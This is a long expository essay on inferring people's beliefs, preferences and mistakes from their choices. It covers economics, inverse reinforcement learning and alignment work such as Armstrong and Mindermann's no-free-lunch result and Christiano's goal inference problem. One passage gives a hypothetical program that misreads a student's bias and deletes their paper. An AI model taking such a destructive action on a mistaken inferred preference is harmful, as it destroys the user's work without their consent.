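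Rational expectations is a stricter assumption than charity because it requires beliefs to be true, not just reasonable given the person's evidence. Lewis also regarded his principles as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, while economists use rational expectations as a working assumption that may be false of a particular person. Lewis's interpreter also knows everything about Karl's body and brain, not just what is in a logbook.

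### What rational expectations buys

Assuming rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption", removes the unknown beliefs and leaves only the payoffs and the discount factor to infer. They mention a 2020 result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that even the discount factor is then identified, given certain restrictions on payoffs. The assumption also supplies the beliefs needed for counterfactual predictions, because the economist assumes that people's beliefs change when the environment does.

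The assumption that someone's beliefs are accurate is most plausible when they have faced the same situation many times and seen the results. Zurcher had years of odometer readings, so Rust could reasonably assume that he knew how fast mileage accumulated. It is more doubtful when a decision is rare, the environment is new or the results arrive slowly. The economist Charles Manski gives the example of young people deciding how long to stay in education. Even economists with large datasets disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is odd to assume that teenagers know the answer.

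A mistaken belief may also last because it keeps people from having the experience that would correct it. Ben believes that new machines wear out quickly, so he never buys one and never finds out how long they last. He can remain too pessimistic indefinitely, even though it costs him money.

An economist who assumes that Ben's belief is correct will conclude that a replacement costs him more than 4.21 and predict that telling Ben the true wear-out rate would change nothing. Under rational expectations, information campaigns about known risks are pointless because everybody already knows the probabilities.

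### Tennis players' beliefs about their serves

Professional sport is a good place to study beliefs because what players want is fairly clear. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether servers aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right or at the body. It assigned the server a payoff of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns were the server's beliefs about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both beliefs could depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves.

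The data came from the Match Charting Project, in which volunteers record professional matches shot by shot. The researchers downloaded 3,587 matches with 548,302 serves, but focused on ten pairings of elite men, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, on hard courts. They first estimated the true probabilities from what happened after each serve, without assuming the players served optimally. They then used dynamic programming to find the best serving strategy against a receiver who doesn't adapt.

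Next, they assumed that each player served optimally, apart from small random shocks, and looked for beliefs that would explain the serves. They did this separately under the assumptions that players try to win the whole game, only the current point or only the current serve. The table gives results for four pairings. The last two columns show how often the server would expect to win a game under the inferred beliefs.

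| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Best strategy | Beliefs if aiming to win the game | Beliefs if aiming to win the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 88% | 64% | 81% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 65% | 71% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% | 58% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 94% | 80% | 85% |

The best strategy improved the players' results for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that Anderson and colleagues tested. It would not have done so if the players' beliefs had been correct and they had served optimally. The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to the players' wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and little of it to an inability to plan.

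The last two columns also show how much the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed payoffs. If Nadal wants to win the game, his serves to Federer make sense only if he is very pessimistic about his chances. If he thinks only about the current point, the inferred beliefs predict about as many wins as he actually gets, although they are still wrong about which direction is best. The model in which the server aims to win the point fitted best in four of the ten pairings, the one for the serve in three and the one for the game in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description of the serves did better than any of these models. Even in tennis, where the researchers knew that players want to win, they had to use the same data to infer both what players believe and how far ahead they look.

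Researchers also disagree about whether the players are making mistakes. Earlier studies, including one from 2023 with almost 500,000 serves, found that servers win points equally often whichever direction they serve, as they should if they are choosing well. Anderson and colleagues respond that small advantages are hard to detect in single points but add up over a game. For example, raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

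A player might also have good reason not to use the computed strategy, because it is predictable and receivers would eventually adapt to it. The researchers accept this, but they also calculated less predictable strategies, which still beat the players' own. One reviewer objected that players know things that aren't in the data, such as how tired they are. The researchers reply that their strategies win more often on average even without this information. They agree that the ultimate test would be a field experiment in which players try the new strategies, which is comparable to telling Ben the true wear-out rate.

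### Agents that pursue known goals

Behaviour can reveal much more about an agent's beliefs when the observer can choose the agent's goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would act under each of many goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

In this method, the observer has the agent choose between two ways of succeeding. In the machine example, the choice might be between a green button, which succeeds if at most $k$ of the next 100 attempts to keep a good machine leave it worn, and a red button, which succeeds if more than $k$ do. A capable agent presses the button more likely to succeed. If the wear-out rate is 20%, it switches from red to green when $k$ reaches about 20. The observer can find this switching point by varying $k$, without looking inside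 the agent.

The theorem covers agents whose chance of reaching each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to $n$ steps. The error in an estimated probability $P$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a wear-out rate of 0.2 and goals with 101 steps, a perfect agent's behaviour reveals the rate to within 0.06, and the error bound rises to just 0.08 for an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one. The researchers also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

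Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that these agents' behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agents can act optimally without knowing them. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the main result to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

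As stated, the theorem recovers the true environment, not the agent's beliefs. Someone with Ben's false belief would press the wrong button for many values of $k$ and might not perform well enough for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model of the world if the assumption is changed slightly, so that the agent performs well by the standards of that model. Ben would switch buttons at about 60, revealing his belief.

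The method works because the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Richens and colleagues present it as the counterpart of planning and inverse reinforcement learning, since each of the three uses two of goal, environment and behaviour to find the third. A programmer can give an AI agent a goal. With people, the nearest equivalent is to pay them for correct predictions, but Aumann's problem returns if the outcome they are predicting affects how much they value the money.

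### Estimating payoffs and beliefs together

Often neither the payoffs nor the beliefs are known. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to infer the payoffs, the beliefs and the real environment from the same demonstrations. They calculate the probability of a recorded sequence as

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

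The strategy $\pi$ depends on the demonstrator's payoffs and beliefs, while $p$ describes the real environment. The algorithm adjusts the payoffs, the beliefs and $p$ until the records are as probable as possible. In simulations, this gave more accurate estimates of payoffs and transition probabilities from limited data, partly because an expert's choices can contain information about actions the expert never took. For example, if a good driver always avoids a short cut, the short cut is probably slow.

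Herman and colleagues restrict the payoffs to weighted sums of known features and describe the transitions with a limited set of parameters. They prove that the main steps of their calculation converge, but this doesn't show that only one answer fits the data. In the machine example, the owner's choices would be just as probable under any pair of costs on the line calculated earlier.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid much of this ambiguity by working in two stages. They first watch people perform tasks with known payoffs and infer how they think their actions affect the world. They then use these beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks. They note in a footnote that their algorithm could in principle work without known payoffs, but that the right beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

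Even when the payoffs are known, observing one task may not be enough to infer what someone believes. If someone steers towards a target, every movement is consistent with believing that any action leads straight to it. To address this, Reddy and colleagues observe several tasks with different targets, so that a single set of beliefs has to explain movements in different directions. They also assume that people expect only results that some available action could produce, as when someone confuses two buttons.

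In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The program could then assist a player by working out where the player expected an action to lead and choosing the action that would really lead there. This doesn't require knowing the player's payoffs, but it assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same.

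In psychology, *Bayesian theory of mind* models how people infer each other's beliefs and desires. In a 2011 study, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants animations of a hungry student on a campus with food trucks. In one animation, the student walks past a Korean truck to look behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that the student's favourite is a third truck, the Mexican one, and that the student had hoped to find it behind the building. The researchers' program calculates how a nearly optimal student would walk under many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs, then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed path likely.

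The program can separate preferences from beliefs here because it tracks what the student can see at each moment. Comparing the student's path before and after looking behind the building is like comparing Ben's behaviour before and after hearing the true wear-out rate. The program's inferences agreed well with the participants' judgements, more closely for desires than for beliefs. But this shows only that the program's reasoning is somewhat like people's, since an animated student has no real beliefs to check the answers against.

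Another approach is to assume that beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the payoffs and beliefs that maximise the average of

$$\log \pi(a|s)+\lambda\log b(s'|s,a)$$

over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the payoffs and beliefs explain the actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what really happened next, and $\lambda$ sets how accurate the researchers expect the demonstrator to be. A value of zero puts no restriction on the beliefs, while a very large value amounts to rational expectations. Wei and colleagues explain that without some such restriction, a program can't tell a high payoff from false optimism, since both make an action look attractive. They say their assumption reduces this problem "to some extent".

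In the machine example, the assumption alone determines the inferred belief. With the right costs, every believed wear-out rate explains the owner's choices equally well, so only the second term distinguishes between them. Any positive $\lambda$, however small, gives an estimate of 20%, the real rate, whatever the owner believes. The tennis estimates also depend on a similar assumption, though less heavily. They use the same probabilities to explain both where players served and what happened afterwards, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1 and pulls the inferred beliefs towards the truth.

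Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train robust strategies, and their algorithms outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots. When $\lambda$ is high, the program learns to predict the worst outcomes wherever it has no data. This makes a robot cautious, but there is no reason to think the demonstrator was equally pessimistic.

Other methods restrict how beliefs form or change. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studied how doctors allocated donated livers as medical knowledge developed. One of its two algorithms assumes that doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that the doctors' behaviour changes smoothly. Both treat changes in how doctors weigh a patient's characteristics as changes in what they know about the benefits of a transplant. If the doctors had instead changed their minds about what was fair, their decisions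 could have looked the same.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study people who gather evidence before deciding, such as a doctor who orders tests before diagnosing a patient. The observer knows which illness the patient had and what the doctor decided, but not the test results. Suppose the doctor works in several hospitals where mistakes have different costs, and uses the same tests in all of them. If the doctor minimises expected costs, then using one hospital's strategy in another can't lower the expected cost there. This gives inequalities that any correct estimate of the costs must satisfy.

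Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report all the costs that satisfy these inequalities, and data from more hospitals narrows the range. If no costs satisfy them, the observer learns that the doctor isn't optimal in this sense. But the method still assumes that the doctor has correct beliefs about how common each illness is and how accurate the tests are.

### Asking people what they expect

Because choices alone can't separate preferences from expectations, Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people about their beliefs instead of assuming them. Survey researchers can ask people for the percentage chance of an event, such as losing their job within a year. Economists can then take beliefs from the answers and infer only preferences from people's choices. If Ben says that 60% of good machines wear out each period, an economist no longer has to invent costs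 to explain his behaviour.

Economists had long distrusted people's answers to questions about probabilities, but Manski found little evidence to justify this distrust. People are generally willing to answer such questions, and their answers can be informative. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that older Americans' estimates of their chances of living to 75 were close to official life tables on average, and that people who gave themselves lower chances were more likely to die in the following years.

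When asked for a probability, people often round to the nearest 5 or 10%, and some say 50% to mean they have no idea. They may also act on something other than the number they give.

Experiments can test that last possibility. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had people play a simple game repeatedly and paid them for accurate predictions of their opponents' moves. The stated predictions differed greatly from the beliefs researchers usually calculate from opponents' past moves, and explained the players' choices better. Replacing the calculated beliefs with the stated predictions also dramatically changed the estimates of other features of the players' behaviour.

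However, researchers have to ask people what they expect around the time they decide. Many of the matches in the tennis database are decades old, so nobody can now find out what those players expected before each serve.

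## What if the decision maker makes mistakes?

So far, every owner has chosen well given their payoffs, beliefs and discount factor. Anna never replaces a worn machine because a replacement costs her a lot, Ben because he holds a false belief, and Clara because she is impatient. David never replaces one either, but he is making a mistake. A replacement costs him 3, a worn machine costs him 1 per period, and he correctly believes that good machines wear out 20% of the time. But whenever his machine is worn, he keeps it because he only compares paying 1 today with paying 3 today and ignores later periods.

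This could be what David wants. If he is about to close the workshop, a new machine would be a waste of money. But suppose he will run the workshop for years and would agree, if asked, that next month's costs matter almost as much as this month's. Then he is making a mistake that lowers the value of his strategy from −4.58 to −6.43, even though his logbook looks the same in both cases.

An adviser could show David the calculation and see whether he starts replacing worn machines. A similar test worked with Ben because he was wrong about a fact, the wear-out rate. But if David changes his behaviour, the adviser may have either corrected a mistake or talked him into caring about something he hadn't cared about before.

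It is no easier to infer what owners want and believe when they replace their machines only some of the time. With payoff shocks, a patient owner for whom a replacement costs 3 and a worn machine costs 1 replaces 42% of worn machines and 6.5% of good ones. An owner who ignores the future does the same if a replacement costs about 2.7 and a worn machine about 2.3. The patient owner is already following the best strategy. But if the other owner's future costs do matter, with a discount factor of 0.9, that owner's best strategy is to replace 84% of worn machines, twice as many as now.

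### Splitting behaviour into a planner and payoffs

To infer what David wants, an observer has to know something about his planner, the procedure he uses to turn payoffs and beliefs into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can infer both the planner and the payoffs from behaviour alone. They assumed the observer has the best possible data and knows the environment and the person's entire strategy $\pi$. A planner $P$ turns a payoff function $r$ into a strategy $P(r)$, and the pair $(P,r)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $P(r)=\pi$.

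Their first result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a theorem showing that no method can succeed without assumptions. For every strategy and every payoff function, some planner produces that strategy from that payoff function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the payoffs and always produces the observed strategy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any payoff function. The table shows five of the pairs of planner and payoff function that fit an owner who never replaces a machine.

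| Planner | Payoffs | Best strategy under these payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| chooses optimally | Anna's (a replacement costs 5) | never replace |
| looks only at the present | David's (a replacement costs 3) | replace worn machines |
| takes the action with the highest payoff | 1 for keeping, 0 for replacing | never replace |
| takes the action with the lowest payoff | −1 for keeping, 0 for replacing | replace every machine in every period |
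| ignores payoffs | 0 for everything | any |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three "degenerate". The first describes a fully rational person who wanted to do exactly what they did, much like the payoffs $r=\log\pi$ that only restated the owner's choice frequencies. The second describes a fully anti-rational person, who always does the opposite of what they want. The third describes an indifferent person, whose behaviour has nothing to do with their wishes. An adviser who believed the second description would tell the owner to replace the machine in every period. Under the original costs of 1 and 3, that strategy has a value of −30, and no strategy has a lower value.

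An adviser can't escape by choosing a cautious strategy. The *regret* of a strategy is the value that someone loses by following it instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any strategy $\pi$

$$\max_{r}\,\text{Reg}(\pi,r)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,r}\,\text{Reg}(\pi',r)$$

Behaviour rules out no payoff function, so whatever the adviser recommends, the true payoff function could be one under which the regret is at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

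Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. An observer can't infer what someone should have done from a record of what they did without assuming how the two are related.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists also face countless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that the degenerate pairs are contrived and that a preference for simplicity would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They argue as follows:

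1. Any compatible pair contains the person's strategy, because running the planner on the payoffs produces it. The simplest pair therefore can't be much simpler than the strategy itself.
2. Given the strategy, a few lines of code build each degenerate pair. For the fully rational one, the program assigns a payoff of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest payoff.
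3. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, with $K(P_{\text{deg}},r_{\text{deg}})\le \min K(P,r)+c$ for some small constant $c$.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a payoff function from its negative. For any planner $P$, define a reversed planner $-P$ that does with $r$ whatever $P$ would do with $-r$. Then $(-P)(-r)=P(r)$, so the reversed planner with the reversed payoffs produces the same behaviour. Reversing both adds only two minus signs to the program. Anna might dislike costs and choose well, or she might love costs and always choose what is worst by her own preferences.

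These results leave open whether the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is as simple as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex, because it must specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such differences, unlike the fully rational pair, under which every bid is exactly what the person wanted.

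People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Which explanation of behaviour is sensible therefore depends partly on the person judging it, and we can't get information about that person from the behaviour, however closely we observe it.

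Observing more environments doesn't solve the problem either. A second wear-out rate identified the owner's payoffs up to a constant, but only because the observer knew that the owner followed the softmax rule. An owner who maximises $r$ and one who minimises $-r$ behave identically at every wear-out rate. The indifferent planner also fits any number of environments, since it can be defined as a list of what the owner does in each.

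Armstrong's follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* uses a comparison with physics to explain why this ambiguity matters. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can refute this, but none is needed, because engineers would build the same satellites under either theory. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but a machine built to satisfy the person's wishes would act differently depending on which explanation it used.

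A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. This person may want to keep drinking coffee and avoiding heroin. They may prefer to give up coffee but be unable to wake up without it. Or they may be making a mistake by avoiding heroin, because they would want it if they tried it. With a suitable planner, each explanation predicts the same behaviour, but the person would need different help in each case.

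### Testing the premises

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers. Ordinary programming languages satisfy this condition, so the restriction seems mild.

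Other measures of complexity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent pair simple, because it takes no longer to run than the person's own strategy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain simple if the planner can read the program that computes the payoffs. Requiring the planner and the payoffs to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some states and fully rational in the others.

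The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published three reviews of it. One reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any data on them, and pointed out that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. Another thought that the no-free-lunch theorem was too close to the one by Everitt and colleagues, and that the real contribution was the result on simplicity. This reviewer also objected that the submitted version assumed, without justification, that the sensible pair is complex, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. A later version presents that assumption as a conjecture.

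The objection about performance is fair for imitation, but it doesn't help an adviser who wants to know whether the behaviour was a mistake. The objection about complexity is more important. If each additional bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, a sensible pair that is ten bits longer than a degenerate one is about a thousand times less probable. But nobody has measured this difference in length for a real person.

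The theorems also show that an observer needs some assumption, but not that it must be strong. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. It doesn't exclude the fully rational pair, so it doesn't settle whether David is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

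Evidence from inside the decision maker might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see which calculation she made would know which she wanted. With a real person, however, the observer would first have to work out which brain activity represents the odds.

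### Goal inference with unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that inferring goals would remain hard even without practical obstacles. In what Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem "wide open".

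Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. In the easy goal inference problem, the table's predictions are already perfect, so this method cannot improve it. A machine that uses the table can behave exactly like the person but no better. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair", and doubts that writing one down would be easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

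Asking what the brain is optimising is a principled approach, but it probably won't tell us what people want in the usual sense. Evolution shaped the brain, so the likeliest answer is something like reproductive success.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave almost rationally and a simple model of errors is roughly right. The exception does not cover designing a city or running a company. This fits the successes described earlier, such as those with taxi routes and helicopter flight. Christiano also leaves open the possibility that solutions for narrow tasks could be used to build a general one.

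Christiano's problem resembles a paradox that Rust saw in economics, where structural estimation works only for people who already choose well and so need no advice. For example, an adviser who assumes that David plans ahead will infer that a replacement costs him more than 4.21, and will advise him to keep choosing as he does.

This paradox is less severe when conditions change. An owner who has learned by experience how to manage one type of machine may still need help with a new type. Payoffs inferred from the owner's choices about the old machines could then be useful, provided those choices were good. Rust doubts that people generally choose well, and gives the example of investors who panic and sell their shares at the bottom of a temporary crash.

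### Building known biases into the model

Psychologists have documented many systematic mistakes, and an observer can build these into the planner. One is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight on a payoff falls steeply over the first few days and then more slowly. If a payoff $d$ days away has a weight of $1/(1+d)$, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. After 30 days, the same person changes their mind and takes the $100.

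This produces another owner who never replaces a worn machine. Emma has the usual costs, correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.9, but she discounts everything after today by an extra 20%. When her machine is worn, she plans to replace it next period. She values keeping it until then at −6.13 and replacing it today at −6.30, so she waits. Next period she faces the same choice and waits again.

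Unlike David, Emma would gladly sign a contract today for a replacement next period. An observer who saw her sign could tell that her plans and her actions conflict. But to call her delay a mistake, the observer must still judge that her plans reflect what she wants better than her actions do.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. The program allows for people who discount hyperbolically, whether or not they foresee their own changes of mind. In one example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The program infers that this person either behaves very randomly or prefers the café but gave in to temptation. In another, someone takes a long detour to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. That person may have foreseen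 the temptation, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

The program also looked at three walks by the same person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. A standard method would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because people who like doughnuts best have no reason to avoid the shop. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

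This shows that a model of temptation can reverse the usual conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the new conclusion is right. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, 54% is hardly different from an even split. The walker was also imaginary, so Evans and colleagues could only compare the program's conclusions with other people's guesses. They say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

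Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so the student can write it again.

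### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a payoff function and produces a strategy. Training can adjust the network to fit the behaviour when the payoffs are known, or adjust the payoffs when the network is fixed. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the payoffs in some tasks.

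The demonstrators were 12 programs that moved around small mazes, where a few squares had positive or negative payoffs. Some of them planned only a few steps ahead, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers inferred payoffs from 8,000 demonstrations and measured what share of the maximum true payoff an optimal planner would get by pursuing the inferred payoffs. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves in new mazes.

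| Method | Share of the maximum payoff, average over 12 demonstrators | Correct predictions for the optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| assume optimal choice | 67% | 61% |
| assume softmax choice | 80% | 60% |
| learn the planner from tasks with known payoffs | 90% | 62% |
| learn planner and payoffs together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 64% |
| learn planner and payoffs together, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

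The last row illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. When the program did not assume that the demonstrators were close to optimal, it predicted their behaviour better than any other method but learned almost nothing about the payoffs.

Both of the other learning methods did better on average than assuming a fixed planner. However, the neural network was an imprecise planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimal choice, the share for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the loss from the imprecise network is much larger than the gain from learning the demonstrator's biases.

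Their full results are more mixed. The exact calculation recovered 88% to 99% for all six demonstrators that acted without randomness, including the biased ones. But it recovered only 9% for two of the six that acted with some randomness, and about 48% for two others. Learning the planner therefore clearly improved the results for some demonstrators but worsened them for others. All the demonstrators were programs whose biases the researchers had written, and the researchers say real people probably use different planners for different kinds of task.

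### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

Any model of human decisions will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how sensitive the inferred payoffs are to errors in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a person with true payoffs $r^*$ who behaves according to a model $g$, while the observer assumes a different model $f$. The observer then infers payoffs $r_h$ that satisfy $f(r_h)=g(r^*)$. The assumed model is robust if $r_h$ is always close to $r^*$.

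They measure closeness with a distance called STARC, which is 0 if two payoff functions rank all strategies in the same order and can be as large as 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In their longer study, Skalse and Abate show that the assumption of optimal choice isn't robust to any error in the model. The softmax rule tolerates several kinds of error. For example, if an observer assumes the payoff shocks are half their real size, all the inferred payoffs are halved too, but the best strategy stays the same.

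But none of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. In the worst case, the distance between the inferred and true payoffs is at least 0.5. This is because payoff terms that leave behaviour unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer can explain the logbook with payoffs that include a loan, in which the owner pays 890 in one period and receives 1,000 in the next if the machine is then worn. The loan breaks even at 0.89, but at 0.9 the 1,000 is worth 900, so the owner would gain 10 each time, more than any real cost in the problem. Under these payoffs, the owner should never give up a worn machine.

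This worst case depends on allowing payoffs of any form. If the observer also knows that keeping a good machine costs nothing and that a replacement costs the same in both states, such loans are impossible. Assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 then changes the inferred cost of a worn machine by less than 2%. Only a large error changes the inferred cost substantially. For example, an observer who assumes that the patient owner ignores the future infers a cost of 2.3 instead of 1.

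Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in measuring behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred payoffs, but they note that their proof relies on payoff functions that are close to zero everywhere, which are unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. Many of their results require that a single payoff function fits the data best and that the fit worsens quickly away from it. Small errors in the model of the person then cause only small errors in the inferred payoffs. Skalse and Abate object that several payoff functions usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the fit has the required shape. They also criticise the paper's distance measure, which can count doubling every payoff as a large error. The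 machine example suggests that both sides are partly right, because the hopeful result applies, but only after someone supplies outside information that narrows down the payoffs.

According to Skalse and Abate, experiments in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) confirm that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Chan and colleagues also found that biases can make behaviour more informative if the observer models them correctly. For example, an optimist who acts as if the best outcome will happen shows, by choosing between two gambles, which of the two best outcomes they prefer. A rational person's choice might not show this, because it depends on the average payoff of each gamble.

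### Assuming the payoffs and testing for mistakes

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that an observer who already knows what someone wants can infer their mistakes from their choices. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and someone accepts worse odds to bet on tails instead of heads. If they only want to win money, this choice reveals a false belief about coins. The conclusion depends on that assumption, because someone who enjoys betting on tails isn't making a mistake.

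Jarrett and colleagues use the same idea in a method called *inverse bounded rational control*. The investigator chooses the payoffs the decision maker ought to pursue. The method then estimates how closely the decision maker's actions follow those payoffs, how optimistic their view of the environment is, and how readily they change their beliefs.

One experiment tested the method on simulated doctors who could order tests before making a diagnosis. Each test lost the doctor 1 point and was right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 36. An unbiased doctor waited for three positive results before diagnosing the disease, but two biased doctors needed only two. One of them read too much into each test, and the other read the tests correctly but demanded too little evidence. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributed both doctors' behavior to caring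 less about mistakes. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.7 times as much as a correct one to the first doctor and 2.6 times as much to the second, when the true figure was 3.6. The new method could tell the two biases apart.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to decisions about brain scans for 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Doctors appeared less optimistic when a patient had a genetic risk factor, was a woman or was over 75, which agrees with medical knowledge about risk. But the researchers chose the payoffs. If doctors consider a missed diagnosis worse for some patients than for others, the researchers could mistake that difference for pessimism. They accept this limit and describe their estimates as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a claim about what doctors actually think.

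Rust avoids the paradox by assuming the firm's payoff, which is usually profit. For example, Cho and colleagues studied a hotel whose pricing system recommended unusually high prices in a slow August. An economist who had to infer the hotel's goals from its prices could conclude that it liked charging a lot in August. If the economist instead assumes that the hotel wants profit, they can test whether the high prices were a mistake by estimating how many guests would have come at lower prices and calculating whether the hotel would have earned more.

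Estimating this demand is difficult because hotels raise prices when they expect to be full, so high prices and full rooms occur together. An analyst who overlooks this might conclude that guests prefer expensive rooms. Rust's two-step method for firms corrects for this problem by using its estimate of the existing pricing rule. The firm can then test the computed prices in a controlled experiment and measure the revenue.

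Even a firm may not be trying to maximise profit. Rust cites evidence that the share prices of listed companies differ from the present value of their dividends, and asks what objective, "if any", managers are trying to maximise. A hotel might keep its August prices high to protect its reputation for luxury. An economist who looked only at that month's profit would record this as a mistake.

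## Is it enough to predict what people will do?

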